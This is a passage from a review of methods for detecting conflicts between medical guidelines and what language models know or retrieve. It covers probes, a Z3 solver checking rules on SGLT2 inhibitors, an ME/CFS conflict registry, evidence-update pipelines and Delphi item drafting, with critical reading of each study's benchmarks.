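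*Beyond Black-Box Interventions* (2025) used a probe in a working RAG system called ProbeRAG. The system breaks the retrieved text into single statements and discards those least relevant to the question, because irrelevant text made agreement and conflict harder to tell apart. It then passes each remaining statement through the model, and the probe classifies the model's hidden state. For three models, the probes were 97% to 98% accurate on new examples from the dataset used to train the probes, but only 80% to 89% on three other datasets.

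False alarms accumulate here as well. If a probe with 87% accuracy errs equally often on statements that agree with the model and statements that conflict with it, and its errors are independent, ten statements that all agree with the model have a 75% chance of producing at least one flag. ProbeRAG also uses its flags to increase the model's attention to the conflicting text, although the probe detects only that the text and the model disagree, not which is right.

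It is also uncertain what the probes have learned to recognise. Researchers usually create conflicts by replacing a true fact with a false one, so a probe could partly be detecting that a statement is false or odd. *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models* (2026) raises the related concern that methods relying on such altered texts confuse where an answer came from with how the model resolved a conflict. A revised guideline differs from these altered texts because the new statement is correct and the model's knowledge is out of date.

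Other methods give more detail than a yes or no. *Diagnosing Knowledge Conflict in Multimodal Long-Chain Reasoning* (2026) applies a probe at every step as models that handle both images and text write out their reasoning, so it can locate the point at which a conflict arises. *ERA* (2026) calculates a conflict score, κ, from estimates of how well the model's knowledge and the retrieved text each support giving an answer. With Dempster's rule, a standard formula for combining evidence, the score is:

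κ = m_model(S) × m_text(U) + m_model(U) × m_text(S)

S means "supported", U means "unsupported", and m is the weight a source gives to either one, with any remaining weight representing uncertainty. If the model gives 0.7 to S and 0.1 to U, and the text gives 0.1 to S and 0.8 to U, κ is 0.57. But if the model gives a threshold of 140 with high confidence and the guideline clearly states 130, both sources support an answer. If each gives 0.9 to S and 0.05 to U, κ is only 0.09, even though the two answers contradict each other.

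Hospitals that use commercial models through an API generally cannot read hidden states, so they can only compare texts and answers. The ProbeRAG and LLaMA-3-8B probes were also trained on general facts, mostly about people, places and things. It is not yet known whether a probe would react to a treatment threshold that changed from 140 to 130.

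## Finding contradictions between guidelines with formal logic

Two guidelines for different diseases can each be sound and still give incompatible advice for a patient who has both. About one in three people has multimorbidity (two or more long-term conditions), according to *Are Canadian Clinical Practice Guidelines Accounting for Adults With Multiple Chronic Diseases?*, but most guidelines focus on a single disease.

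In *Drug-disease and drug-drug interactions* (Dumbreck, Flynn and colleagues, 2015), a general practitioner and two pharmacists checked by hand how the drugs in the NICE guideline for type 2 diabetes interact with 11 other common conditions and with other recommended drugs. They found 32 potentially serious interactions between a drug and a disease, 27 of them involving chronic kidney disease, and 133 between two drugs. The diabetes guideline mentioned three of these 165 interactions.

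*Is 'too much medicine' a guideline‐driven phenomenon?* points out that guideline panels cannot work through every combination this way because there are thousands of them. Xie and Du automated the search. Their system uses language models to turn each recommendation into a rule of the form "if condition C, then action A". A program called a solver then tests whether any patient could meet the conditions of two rules whose actions clash.

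### What a solver does

A solver checks whether a set of conditions can all be true at once. It returns "sat" (satisfiable) if they can and "unsat" if they cannot. *Neurosymbolic Clinical Trial Matching via LLM-Driven Abduction and Logical Verification* (2026) gives the example of a trial that accepts people aged at least 18 and a patient who is 52. Both statements can be true, so the solver returns "sat". For a patient of 16, it would return "unsat".

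The user can also leave the age open. Given "at least 18" and "under 65", the solver finds an age that fits, such as 40. Given "at least 18" and "under 12", it returns "unsat" (unsatisfiable), which proves that nobody could join two trials with those limits. The proof covers every possible age without the solver trying each one. Xie and Du use Z3, a solver that handles numbers as well as true-or-false statements.

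### From a sentence to a rule

The system has six steps. The same language model, DeepSeek-V3.1, does all the language work, with separate instructions for each task.

1. An extractor keeps recommendations about drugs that name both a group of patients and an action.
2. A text-matching method groups similarly worded recommendations.
3. An "entity agent" links each disease, test and drug to its code in a standard medical vocabulary, so that different names for one drug count as the same drug.
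4. A "predicate agent" turns these items into statements that are true or false for a given patient. "Insulin" is neither, but "the patient takes insulin" is one or the other.
5. A "rule agent" joins the statements with "and", "or" and "not", and chooses an action from a fixed list that includes recommend, consider, avoid, contraindicate, continue and stop.
6. Z3 compares the conditions of two rules, and the system checks whether their actions are compatible.

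### Intrinsic, implication and local conflicts

If two rules have conditions P and Q, three queries establish how the two groups of patients relate by testing whether anyone could meet both conditions (P ∧ Q), only P (P ∧ ¬Q), or only Q (Q ∧ ¬P).

| Kind of conflict | P ∧ Q | P ∧ ¬Q | Q ∧ ¬P | What it means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intrinsic | sat | unsat | unsat | Both rules cover exactly the same patients |
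| Implication | sat | unsat | sat | P covers a subgroup of the patients in Q |
| Local | sat | sat | sat | The two groups partly overlap |

Two rules with conditions P and Q do not conflict if P ∧ Q is unsatisfiable, because no patient can receive both pieces of advice. For a conflict, the actions must also clash, with one rule allowing a drug and the other prohibiting it. When the actions differ only in degree, such as "recommend" and "consider", Xie and Du call the pair a disagreement.

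The formulas for implication and local conflicts also exclude pairs that meet a condition named "SpecPrior", which the paper does not define. The name suggests an exemption for when a specific rule takes priority over a general one. The number of conflicts depends heavily on how broad that exemption is.

### A drug that one rule recommends and another forbids

Xie and Du's main example concerns SGLT2 inhibitors, a class of diabetes drugs that also protect the heart and kidneys. The example uses eGFR, a blood-test estimate of how well the kidneys filter. Lower numbers mean worse function.

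- **Rule A:** if the patient has type 2 diabetes and chronic kidney disease with an eGFR of 30 to 45, recommend an SGLT2 inhibitor.
- **Rule B:** if the patient has symptomatic hypotension (blood pressure low enough to cause symptoms such as dizziness), an SGLT2 inhibitor is contraindicated.

Neither rule mentions the other's condition, and neither is wrong about the patients its panel had in mind. The three queries show where they meet:

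| Query | Result | A patient who fits |
|---|---|---|
| A ∧ B | sat | Diabetes, kidney disease, eGFR 38, symptomatic hypotension |
| A ∧ ¬B | sat | Diabetes, kidney disease, eGFR 38, normal blood pressure |
| B ∧ ¬A | sat | Symptomatic hypotension, no diabetes |

All three are satisfiable and the actions are opposites, so this is a local conflict. Only the patient in the top row receives both instructions. In Z3's input language, a check on that patient could look like this:

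```
(declare-const diabetes Bool)
(declare-const kidney_disease Bool)
(declare-const egfr Real)
(declare-const hypotension Bool)

; facts from the patient's record
(assert diabetes)
(assert kidney_disease)
(assert (= egfr 38))
(assert hypotension)

; condition of rule A
(assert (and diabetes kidney_disease (>= egfr 30) (<= egfr 45)))
; condition of rule B
(assert hypotension)

(check-sat)
```

The solver returns "sat", which indicates a conflict because both rules apply to this patient. If the record instead contained `(assert (not hypotension))`, the result would be "unsat" and the doctor could follow rule A. Deleting the four facts from the record makes the query test whether there could be any patient to whom both rules apply. Xie and Du asked only this general question, about pairs of rules, without using patients' records.

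This overlap is unlikely to be rare. SGLT2 inhibitors can deplete the body's fluid, and the US label for one of them, FDA's *JARDIANCE (empagliflozin tablets), for oral use*, lists an eGFR below 60 as a risk factor for this and for low blood pressure. The patients in rule A are therefore more likely than most to develop the problem in rule B. The International Society of Nephrology's *Nuts and Bolts of SGLT2i Therapy* (2025) gives a similar warning about people with kidney disease and those on diuretics, which increase urine output.

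But the label's September 2023 version lists only two contraindications, dialysis and hypersensitivity to the drug or its ingredients, so it does not forbid the drug in symptomatic hypotension. Under the label, fluid depletion should be corrected before treatment starts. With that wording, rules A and B would describe a sequence of steps rather than a deadlock. The system's list of actions has no entry for "correct this first", so a translation could easily lose the difference.

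### Results on 12 Chinese guidelines

Xie and Du applied the system to 12 guidelines on SGLT2 inhibitors from branches of the Chinese Medical Association and related societies. One author, who has training in medicine and data science, checked 565 of the resulting rules against the original text. A rule passed only if its conditions and action all matched, and 80.1% passed.

The most common error, in 63 rules, was omitting the diagnosis. When a guideline names the disease only in a heading, such as "Treatment for type 2 diabetes", the recommendation below it can become a rule for everyone. In 23 rules, the system misidentified a drug or other item. Another 14 had incorrect conditions, such as a reversed "less than" sign, and nine had the wrong action or strength. Z3 applies logic exactly, but its answers are still wrong when the rules are mistranslated.

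After correcting the errors by hand, the researchers used Z3 to compare the rules. It found 37 pairs with intrinsic conflicts, 115 with implication conflicts and 2,442 with local conflicts. The paper reports that 90.6% of conflicts were local, but these counts give 94.1% (2,442 of 2,594). Including the 73 redundant pairs, which give the same advice twice, lowers the share to 91.6%, which still does not match the reported figure.

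Xie and Du built a benchmark of 226 pairs (97 conflicting, 69 redundant and 60 unrelated) to compare the system with language models working alone. This time the system ran without human correction. The last column is calculated from the recall.

| System | Precision | Recall | F1 | Conflicts found, of 97 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 alone | 0.727 | 0.082 | 0.148 | 8 |
| Qwen-Max | 0.750 | 0.093 | 0.165 | 9 |
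| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.500 | 0.144 | 0.224 | 14 |
| GPT-5 | 0.750 | 0.186 | 0.298 | 18 |
| Rules and solver | 0.826 | 0.898 | 0.861 | 87 |

The most informative comparison is with DeepSeek-V3.1, because the full system uses the same model. DeepSeek alone found eight conflicts, while the full system, which used DeepSeek only to translate recommendations and Z3 to compare them, found about 87. The advantage was much smaller for redundant pairs, where the system's F1 was 0.729 and DeepSeek's was 0.616. All the language models also did worse as the researchers added more unrelated rules to each pair, up to eight.

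### How far the benchmark supports the claim

The benchmark may favour the system because Xie and Du built it from the system's own output. Clinical experts reviewed and corrected the candidate pairs, but they did not first list conflicts from their own reading of the guidelines. If the extractor had discarded a recommendation, any conflict involving it was unlikely to enter the benchmark, and missing that conflict would not lower the system's score.

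If 80.1% of the translated rules are correct and errors are independent, both rules in a pair will be correct only 64% of the time. Yet the uncorrected system found 90% of the conflicts. Some translation errors don't prevent detection, since a rule that has lost its diagnosis will still conflict with a rule that forbids the same drug. The way the researchers chose the pairs may also explain part of the gap. A fairer test would have clinicians compile the list of conflicts independently, as Dumbreck and colleagues did.

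The models' low scores also depend partly on how a conflict is defined. A program that labelled all 226 pairs as conflicts would have a precision of 0.429, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.60, twice GPT-5's score. GPT-5 was right about three quarters of the pairs it flagged, so its main failing was that it flagged very few. It may have missed the overlap between conditions or treated a contraindication as an ordinary exception to a recommendation, as most doctors would, but the scores do not distinguish these explanations.

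Local conflicts, which the paper presents as its central finding, make up 94% of the conflicts in the guidelines but only 20 of the 97 in the benchmark, because Xie and Du kept the rare types and sampled the common ones. A score on 20 examples is imprecise. If the system found 18, its true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 70% to 97%.

The precision of 0.826 would not carry over to a hospital's library either. It implies that the system wrongly flagged about 18 of the 129 pairs without a conflict, or 14%. In the benchmark, 43% of the pairs conflict. If only 5% of the pairs in a library conflicted and the error rates stayed the same, about three in four flags would be false.

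### Conflicts that are not contradictions

Under Xie and Du's definition, two rules form a local conflict if one recommends a drug for one condition, the other forbids it in another, and a patient could have both conditions. This describes nearly every contraindication. For example, guidelines recommend penicillin for some infections and forbid it in people with a penicillin allergy, and doctors don't consider this a contradiction. Unless the undefined "SpecPrior" condition removes such pairs, many of the 2,442 local conflicts may be ordinary exceptions.

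Counting pairs also inflates the number of conflicts. If 60 rules recommend SGLT2 inhibitors for some patients and 40 forbid them for others, they can form 2,400 conflicting pairs. A doctor would see at most 40 reasons not to prescribe the drug, and probably fewer, because different guidelines repeat the same reasons.

The solver can also report conflicts that no real patient would face. The US label for empagliflozin advises against using it to control blood sugar in type 1 diabetes, while guidelines recommend it in type 2. If the system represents the two diagnoses as separate true-or-false statements, Z3 will allow a patient to have both and report a local conflict. To prevent this, someone must add a rule that the two diagnoses exclude each other, and similar rules for many other diagnoses.

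Some of the implication conflicts are only differences in strength. The paper's example is a pair of rules on metformin, another diabetes drug. One contraindicates it when the eGFR is below 30, and the other advises avoiding it below 45. A patient with an eGFR of 25 meets both conditions, and neither rule allows the drug. By the paper's own definitions, this is a disagreement rather than a conflict, but the benchmark puts both under one label. The same is true of its intrinsic category. Together, the two categories account for 77 of the 97 "conflicts", and the paper does not report how many of those involve opposite advice.

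Local conflicts can also arise from an outdated threshold within a single disease, although Xie and Du attribute them to multimorbidity. They note that older guidelines often excluded patients with an eGFR below 30 from SGLT2 inhibitors, while newer ones lowered the limit to 20 or 25. Suppose an old rule forbids the drug below 30 and a new one recommends it from 20 upwards. A patient at 15 meets only the old condition, a patient at 50 meets only the new one, and a patient at 25 meets both. All three queries therefore return "sat", and the pair counts as a local conflict.

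The 37 intrinsic pairs are closer to what most people would call a contradiction. In the paper's example, both rules cover patients with an eGFR below 15 or on dialysis, but one continues the SGLT2 inhibitor and the other stops it. Nothing in how the rules define these patients explains the difference.

### Whether newer models have caught up

Xie and Du presented their work at the AAAI conference in January 2026 (Underline, 2026), and nobody appears to have published a test of newer models on their 226 pairs. The comparison with GPT-5 is therefore old, and the score of 0.298 may greatly understate what current models can do unaided.

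Later projects have used newer models to write rules. *MedGuideX* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to convert 3,796 recommendations into decision trees, and 2,800 of them (74%) passed a check that they were complete and supported by the guideline. A language model did the checking, so the 74% is not comparable with the 80.1% that a human auditor found.

*More Reasoning Is Not Always Better* (Lu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest later evidence, though it covers applying guidelines rather than finding conflicts between them. The researchers had GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 draft guideline rules as computer code, which they then tested and reviewed. They gave the code and a language model the same facts about each of a set of lung cancer patients. The code chose the treatment scenario that matched the clinicians' plan in 79.9% of cases. The language model matched it in 59.5% when it had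 the guideline's own criteria, and in 58.3% when it also reasoned step by step.

These results also support having a language model read the text and a fixed procedure apply the logic. But Lu and colleagues tested only small models, of seven or eight billion parameters, at applying the rules. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 might have done as well as the code.

The study also shows how much a rule-based system depends on its description of the patient. In a related test, agreement with the clinicians' plans fell from 67.0% to 24.7% when the code received a free-text summary and a model-predicted cancer stage instead of structured facts. To run the SGLT2 query on a real patient, a system would first have to identify "symptomatic hypotension" from notes in which a nurse may have written only that the patient felt faint on standing.

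### Why detection does not pick a winner

A "sat" result from Z3 for rules A and B means that one patient can meet both conditions. It doesn't show how much the drug would protect that patient's kidneys, how dangerous the low blood pressure is, or which guideline has better evidence. Swapping "recommend" and "contraindicate" between the two rules would produce the same result. Xie and Du accept that the system only flags the overlap and that someone must then set a clinical priority.

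An earlier system did choose between treatments, but people had to supply the priorities. In *A Flexible Approach for Finding Optimal Paths with Minimal Conflicts*, Bowles and Caminati (2017) used Z3 to plan care for a hypothetical 79-year-old woman with five diseases. She comes from a well-known 2005 paper by Cynthia Boyd, in which following every relevant guideline meant taking 12 medicines (*Epidemiological strategies for adapting clinical practice guidelines*). Bowles and Caminati hand-coded NICE's treatment pathways for the five diseases. The pathways included 127 medicines, with 3,481 known interactions between them.

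The researchers scored each minor interaction −100, each moderate one −1,000 and each major one −5,000, and added points for effectiveness. Z3 then searched for the combination of treatments with the highest total. The search took about 28 seconds, and the chosen plan still contained two moderate interactions and one minor one.

With these scores, the solver selects four moderate interactions over one major one if the treatments are equally effective. If the researchers had scored a major interaction at −3,000, it would select the major one. Logic cannot determine which score is right, and Bowles and Caminati say that an expert in the field must choose.

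When two rules conflict, the best answer is often one that neither contains. For kidney patients whose eGFR falls by more than 30% on an SGLT2 inhibitor, KDIGO (2022), an international kidney guideline, advises checking for fluid depletion and considering a lower dose of diuretic. A patient to whom rules A and B both apply might likewise be able to take the drug safely after a change to another medicine. The dispute over dialysis can also be narrowed by dividing the patients covered by the two contradictory rules into two groups, because KDIGO considers it reasonable to continue the drug when the eGFR falls below 20, but not once dialysis begins. Z3 cannot produce either solution unless someone has already written it as a rule.

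## Recording guideline disagreements in advance and having experts settle them

Specialists often know about a disagreement between guidelines long before anyone asks an AI system about it. A developer can record such disagreements in a conflict registry, a maintained list of what each source recommends. The system then looks up the conflict instead of having to detect it. Solvers like Xie and Du's could generate candidate entries, but so far people have mostly had to write them.

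*ARCagent* (Chen, 2026) describes a question-answering system built around a registry for one illness, myalgic encephalomyelitis/chronic fatigue syndrome (ME/CFS). A registry's value depends on how accurate its entries are.

### The dispute over treating ME/CFS

ME/CFS is a chronic illness of unknown cause, which doctors diagnose from symptoms because no laboratory test or scan can confirm it. The core symptom is post-exertional malaise, a worsening of symptoms that can last for days or weeks after even mild physical or mental effort. The dispute concerns two therapies. In graded exercise therapy (GET), a therapist works out how much activity a patient can manage and then increases it in fixed steps. Cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT) is a talking therapy that addresses how thoughts, feelings, behaviour and physical symptoms affect one another.

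NICE recommended cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT) and graded exercise therapy for ME/CFS in 2007, but changed its position in 2021. In *Myalgic encephalomyelitis (or encephalopathy)/chronic fatigue syndrome*, NICE tells clinicians not to offer any programme that uses fixed increases in activity. People who want an exercise programme can still have a personalised one under a specialist physiotherapist, which begins below their usual level of activity and moves up or down with their symptoms. Clinicians can also still offer CBT to people who want help managing their symptoms, as long as they explain that it is not a cure.

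The other party is Germany's Institute for Quality and Efficiency in Health Care (IQWiG), which assessed the evidence for the federal health ministry. IQWiG's *Myalgic encephalomyelitis / Chronic fatigue syndrome (ME/CFS)* (2023) started from the 85 randomised trials in NICE's review. It excluded 77 because they did not show that at least 80% of participants had post-exertional malaise, which meant that many participants may have had a different condition. IQWiG could use three of the remaining eight trials to assess CBT or GET.

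| Document | Exercise in fixed steps | CBT |
|---|---|---|
| NICE guideline, October 2021 | Do not offer | Offer to those who want help managing symptoms, not as a cure |
| German fatigue guideline, November 2022 | Do not offer activation based on the idea that patients are merely out of condition | Can be offered, especially for accompanying symptoms |
| IQWiG report, April 2023 | Benefits and harms cannot be reliably weighed | A "hint" of short- and medium-term benefit in mild to moderate illness |

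A "hint" is the weakest of IQWiG's levels of certainty. The British and German positions on CBT are close. An IQWiG division head said that the therapy cannot cure the illness but may help people cope a little better. IQWiG also calls its reading of the evidence basically similar to NICE's, since NICE's review found that both therapies improved several outcomes. IQWiG does not issue treatment recommendations, and it complained that readers of its preliminary report had often mistaken its conclusions for them. In Germany, the medical societies issue recommendations, and their fatigue guideline largely follows NICE.

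The underlying disagreement is over how to act when trials show some benefit but recorded harm poorly. None of the three trials makes clear how often graded exercise therapy (GET) triggered post-exertional malaise. NICE's *Rationale and impact* says the committee relied on harms patients described in qualitative research and on its own members' experience. IQWiG's view is that patient surveys cannot establish how common the harm is. Across surveys of more than 4,000 people who had tried GET, an average of 51% said it had made them worse and about 32% said it had helped, but people with strong views may be more likely to answer.

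Some doctors and researchers accuse NICE of playing down the trials, and several members left its committee a few weeks before publication. *Anomalies in the review process and interpretation of the evidence* calls the change since 2007 a "U-turn". The German guideline includes a dissenting opinion against following NICE so closely.

### How ARCagent uses its registry

The system works in six steps:

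1. Chen divided ten sources into 1,706 passages, which average about 155 words. A 2015 report from the US Institute of Medicine supplies 929 of them, the NICE guideline 214 and the IQWiG report 58. Another 18 contain findings from gene-expression and step-count data.
2. The registry lists four conflicts: GET, CBT, the criteria for diagnosing the illness, and its name. For each conflict, it records every guideline's stance, and the passages involved carry a conflict label.
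3. When a question arrives, the system compares it with lists of trigger phrases for the four conflicts. The lists include everyday wording, so "can I exercise with ME/CFS" should trigger the GET entry.
4. The system scores the passages and keeps up to six, with at most two from any one source.
5. If a trigger has matched and the selected passages take different sides, the system adds a notice to the prompt. It instructs the model to present both positions and name the source of each. If the passages agree, the notice reports a consensus instead.
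6. Grok-4.20, a general model from xAI, writes the answer.

The score in the fourth step is a sum:

R = s + B + A + C

Here s is a standard keyword score (BM25, scaled to a common range), which is higher for passages that contain the question's rarer words. B is a bonus for passages on the question's topic, up to 5.0 for post-exertional malaise. A raises the score of passages whose structure suits the type of clinical question. C is the conflict term, which adds 1.0 to the score of a passage with a conflict label when the question is about a registered conflict and subtracts 2.0 when it is not.

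Suppose a NICE passage on GET has a keyword score of 0.9, an unlabelled passage on rest has 0.5, and neither receives a bonus from B or A. If the question contains a trigger phrase, the NICE passage's score rises to 1.9 and it ranks above the passage on rest, which stays at 0.5; otherwise its score falls to −1.1 and it ranks below.

Models often overlook contradictions in what they read, which weakens the detectors described earlier. This design avoids that problem by using a fixed procedure to compare the recorded stances once a trigger matches. The registry is also a plain text file, so a clinician could correct it without retraining anything.

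### Scores on conflict questions

Chen tested the system on 1,200 questions in eight categories, including conflicts between guidelines. Each question has a list of key points that a good answer should contain, and an answer's score is the percentage of those points it covers. "Ordinary retrieval" is a version of ARCagent without the adjusted ranking.

| System | Conflict questions | All questions |
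|---|---|---|
| Grok-4.20 alone | 87.6 | 91.1 |
| Grok-4.20 with ordinary retrieval | 86.2 | 89.3 |
| Grok-4.20 with full ARCagent | 92.5 | 95.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 alone | 90.4 | 89.7 |
| GPT-5.5 alone | 89.4 | 90.2 |

Ordinary retrieval made Grok slightly worse, as it did most of the models in Kim and colleagues' tests. The full system then gained 6.3 points on conflict questions. It beat Claude Sonnet 4.6, which had no documents, by only 2.1 points. If the eight categories are equal in size, each has 150 questions, and 2.1 points is about three questions. Nobody has tried the registry with Claude, so it is unclear whether a model that already does well on these questions would benefit from it.

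It is also doubtful that the registry produced the 6.3-point gain. Full ARCagent differs from the ordinary version in both its topic bonuses and its conflict term, and Chen did not test the two separately. If the registry were responsible, conflict questions should have gained more than the rest, but they didn't. Questions about symptoms and accompanying illnesses gained 6.1 points, questions the system should decline gained 6.9, and questions about how guidelines had changed gained 8.3.

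Chen also removed parts of the library. Without the NICE guideline, which represents one side in both treatment disputes, the conflict score fell by one point, to 91.5. Without IQWiG's report it was 90.7. With only the 18 passages of research data left, it was still 88.5, higher than ordinary retrieval achieved with the whole library. Grok could evidently supply most of the key points without the guidelines. Because the score barely changed when one side's guideline was removed, it is a poor measure of whether a system represents both sides.

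### The benchmark and its judge

Chen created the system, the trigger lists and the benchmark, and someone who knows how the test questions are worded can easily write triggers that match them. The questions began as posts on patient forums, cases from a clinicians' primer and question-and-answer pairs in the guidelines. A language model then produced variations on them, so several test questions may come from the same original. A fairer test would use questions from clinicians who had never seen the trigger lists.

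Chen used Llama-3.1-8B to judge whether an answer covered each key point. This is the same small model that accepted "ladder" as an HIV intervention in Mo and colleagues' experiment. Checking whether an answer mentions a point is an easier task, and Chen took the majority result of three runs. But the method only counts the points covered, so adding a false statement doesn't lower an answer's score.

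To check Llama, the automated judge, three medical graduate students rated 50 question-and-answer pairs on accuracy, caution, citations, usefulness and scope. Their scores averaged 83.3 across all 11 systems, against Llama's 83.1, and Chen concludes that the automated judge is suitable. But the students and Llama ranked the systems differently despite the similar averages. The students gave Grok-4.20 alone 94.1 and ARCagent 93.6, whereas Llama had put ARCagent 4.2 points ahead. With 50 pairs, a half-point difference is too small to favor either system. The students also rated full ARCagent above ordinary retrieval (89.5), but their ratings don't support the claim that it improves on Grok-4.20, the model it runs on.

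### Questions that miss the triggers

The penalty of 2.0 is meant to keep the system from mentioning recorded guideline disagreements when a patient asks about something else. Chen reports that the registry raised no false alarms on questions about sleep or the biology of post-exertional malaise, but does not say how many such questions there were.

The system can miss questions that concern a registered conflict but use unlisted words. Suppose a patient writes, "My therapist wants me to walk five minutes longer every week. Should I?" This describes GET without naming it. If no trigger matches, the system adds no notice about the conflict and also lowers the rank of the labelled passages, including NICE's advice against this kind of programme. The patient could get an answer assembled from general passages on activity, with the most relevant warning ranked below them. The topic bonus B might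 raise the passage again, since it can exceed the penalty, but this depends on how the system classifies the question.

A missed trigger would do less harm if the penalty applied only to the notice and not to the ranking. The developer could also have a language model match questions to registry entries by meaning, but this would lose some of the predictability that makes a registry attractive.

A conflict that isn't in the registry gets no special treatment. Chen argues that the design would transfer to another disease once someone replaces the sources, conflicts and trigger phrases. This is true of the software, but replacing them means redoing most of the work.

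### Errors in the entries themselves

A mistake in a registry entry carries over into every answer that uses the entry. Chen's most serious entry is the disagreement between NICE and IQWiG on CBT. The paper describes NICE as prohibiting CBT as a primary treatment, but NICE advises offering it to manage symptoms, though not as a cure, which is fairly close to IQWiG's position. The entry also compares a guideline with an evidence assessment as though both were recommendations.

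In the paper's own example, ARCagent was asked whether GET is still recommended. It replied that NICE opposes it, then reported a conflict with IQWiG, which it said had found "low-certainty short-term benefit for structured activity in some subgroups". The trials in IQWiG's report did favour GET on some outcomes, but IQWiG concluded that it could not weigh those benefits against possible serious harm. A clinician reading ARCagent's answer would think that a German public body cautiously supports the therapy.

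Only Grok answered the same question correctly, saying that major guidelines do not recommend GET and citing NICE's reasons. Chen's discussion describes Grok as treating GET as an established approach, which contradicts the answer printed in the paper. Grok did not mention IQWiG, but in this case the omission was less misleading than the registry's account of IQWiG.

The position attributed to IQWiG resembles one it gave up. Its preliminary report of autumn 2022 found a hint of benefit for GET. IQWiG's *ME/CFS* (2023) explains that the final version dropped that conclusion after patients and medical societies commented, because the trials could not rule out serious side effects. Whether or not the earlier text influenced the entry, a registry needs to record which version of a document it describes, what type of document it is, which patients it covers and how certain its conclusions are.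 An entry that read "NICE: do not offer; IQWiG: cannot weigh benefit against harm" would have produced a much better answer than one that reduces both positions to for or against.

### Keeping a registry current

Someone has to notice when a source changes and decide what to do about it. The most detailed plan for this concerns heart failure, where large trials appear faster than guideline panels can meet. Zhu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Designing and evaluating large language model-enabled clinical decision support for heart failure*, propose a pipeline with six stages:

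1. Surveillance looks for new guidelines, randomised trials, meta-analyses, safety notices from regulators and statements from major societies.
2. Triage sorts each item by type of heart failure, patients, treatment, comparison, outcome and any sign of harm.
3. Appraisal grades how certain the evidence is and how well it applies to the patients in question.
4. Quarantine holds promising material that is not yet ready to influence recommendations.
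5. A group of heart failure clinicians, pharmacists, methodologists and information specialists approves the material, restricts its use or rejects it.
6. Versioning records the source, date, reasons and approved use, along with a way to undo the change.

A 2024 trial of finerenone in patients whose hearts still pump at or near normal strength illustrates the need. It came after the 2022 US guideline and the 2023 European update, so a system that only looks up those guidelines would miss it. A system that absorbs every new trial would start recommending the drug before anyone had checked whether the trial's patients resembled the patients the system is used for. In the proposed pipeline, the experts would examine the trial while it was held in quarantine. If a clinician asked in the meantime, the system would give the active guideline recommendation and, under a separate label, the new evidence,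 the patients it applies to and the reasons for waiting. Zhu and colleagues would let such evidence inform a specialist's discussion but not drive automated prescribing.

Nobody has reported a test of this proposal, and Zhu and colleagues state that they have no deployed system, performance estimate or patient outcomes. They plan to evaluate the larger system by testing each function separately and replaying old cases, then running it silently alongside real care before any clinical trial. Those tests mostly concern diagnosis, prescribing and warnings. They would not show how long a practice-changing trial stays in quarantine or how often the approval group makes the wrong decision, and the safety of the pipeline depends on both. The proposal also needs a standing committee, which Zhu and colleagues acknowledge some hospitals cannot provide.

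The surveillance stage lists new publications but not retractions. Xu and colleagues' study of retracted trials shows why this matters, since a guideline can lose its supporting evidence while its text stays the same. A registry would need to check whether the trials behind its entries have been retracted, as well as look for new trials.

A guideline's review date can also mislead, because the review may have covered only part of the guideline. NICE's *January 2025 surveillance of myalgic encephalomyelitis (or encephalopathy)/chronic fatigue syndrome* (2025) records a decision not to update the guideline, whose web page now gives 24 January 2025 as the date of its last review. The only evidence check the notice mentions is on diet. Copying the review date into a registry's GET entry would suggest that NICE had re-examined the exercise trials.

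### Turning disagreements into questions for experts

Recording a disagreement in a registry does not by itself resolve it. One established way to try to resolve it is the Delphi method, in which experts vote anonymously on a set of statements over several rounds. After each round they see how the group voted and can change their minds. Anonymity is meant to stop a senior or forceful member from swaying the others.

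*From Divergent Guidelines to Delphi-Ready Items* (Haas, Rinderknecht et al., 2026) gives a template in which experts rate each statement from 1 to 9, where 1 to 3 means disagreement, 4 to 6 uncertainty and 7 to 9 agreement. Consensus might require 75% of the ratings to fall in the same band. If 16 of 20 experts rate a statement between 7 and 9, it passes with 80%. If only 12 do, experts rate it again in the next round, with a summary of the earlier votes and, if necessary, clearer wording. Voting can stop when opinions settle, for instance when less than 5% of ratings change bands between rounds.

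Drawing up the statements by comparing long guidelines line by line is slow. Haas and colleagues used language models for the comparison, with penile cancer as their example. The disease is rare, the evidence on it is limited, and guidelines differ on matters such as when to remove lymph nodes in the groin.

Gemini 2.5 Pro read five guidelines totaling 259 pages and extracted 157 recommendations. Merging those with the same meaning left 68. The model then filled in a grid with a row for each recommendation and a column for each guideline, marking whether the guideline supported the recommendation, gave different advice or did not address it. Gemini, GPT-5.1 and Grok 4 checked the 340 entries. All three confirmed 311 of them, and the other 29 were reassessed to correct any errors.

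All five guidelines supported 15 of the 68 recommendations. The other 53 (78%) became candidates for a vote. The guidelines did not necessarily contradict each other on these 53, because a recommendation counted as unresolved if even one guideline did not mention it. The guidelines also date from 2020 to 2025, so some differences may only reflect their age. The researchers added nine questions from recent literature that none of the guidelines addressed, for a total of 62 candidates.

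The completed grid is close to a conflict registry, with a stance and a justification for every guideline on every point. It is far more thorough than ARCagent's list of four conflicts. Its accuracy is uncertain because no independent experts checked the full grid against the guidelines, and one of the three models that checked it had also filled it in.

### How the experts rated the items

Four penile cancer specialists then rated the 62 items from 1 to 5 on their suitability for a Delphi survey, not on whether their medical content was right. An item passed if its median rating was at least 4 and at least three of the experts gave it a 4 or 5.

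Sixty-one items passed at the first attempt, and all four experts gave 55 of them a 4 or 5. The remaining item had unclear wording. A model revised it using the experts' comments and the original guideline, with instructions to stay faithful to the guideline rather than seek a compromise between it and the four experts' comments. The revised item passed on the second attempt.

Nearly all the items passed, so it is hard to tell from the ratings which were better. One expert gave 60 of the 62 items a score of 4. Kendall's W, which measures agreement between raters' rankings from 0 (none) to 1 (identical), was 0.314. Haas and colleagues attribute this value partly to the high scores and warn against treating the acceptance rate as proof that the items are valid. All four experts were urologists or urological cancer specialists working in Germany, while the guidelines came from both Europe and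 North America.

The study did not include a Delphi vote, so it settled none of the 53 open recommendations. It also did not compare the method with a manual one, so it is unclear whether the models saved time or missed conflicts that a careful reader would have found.

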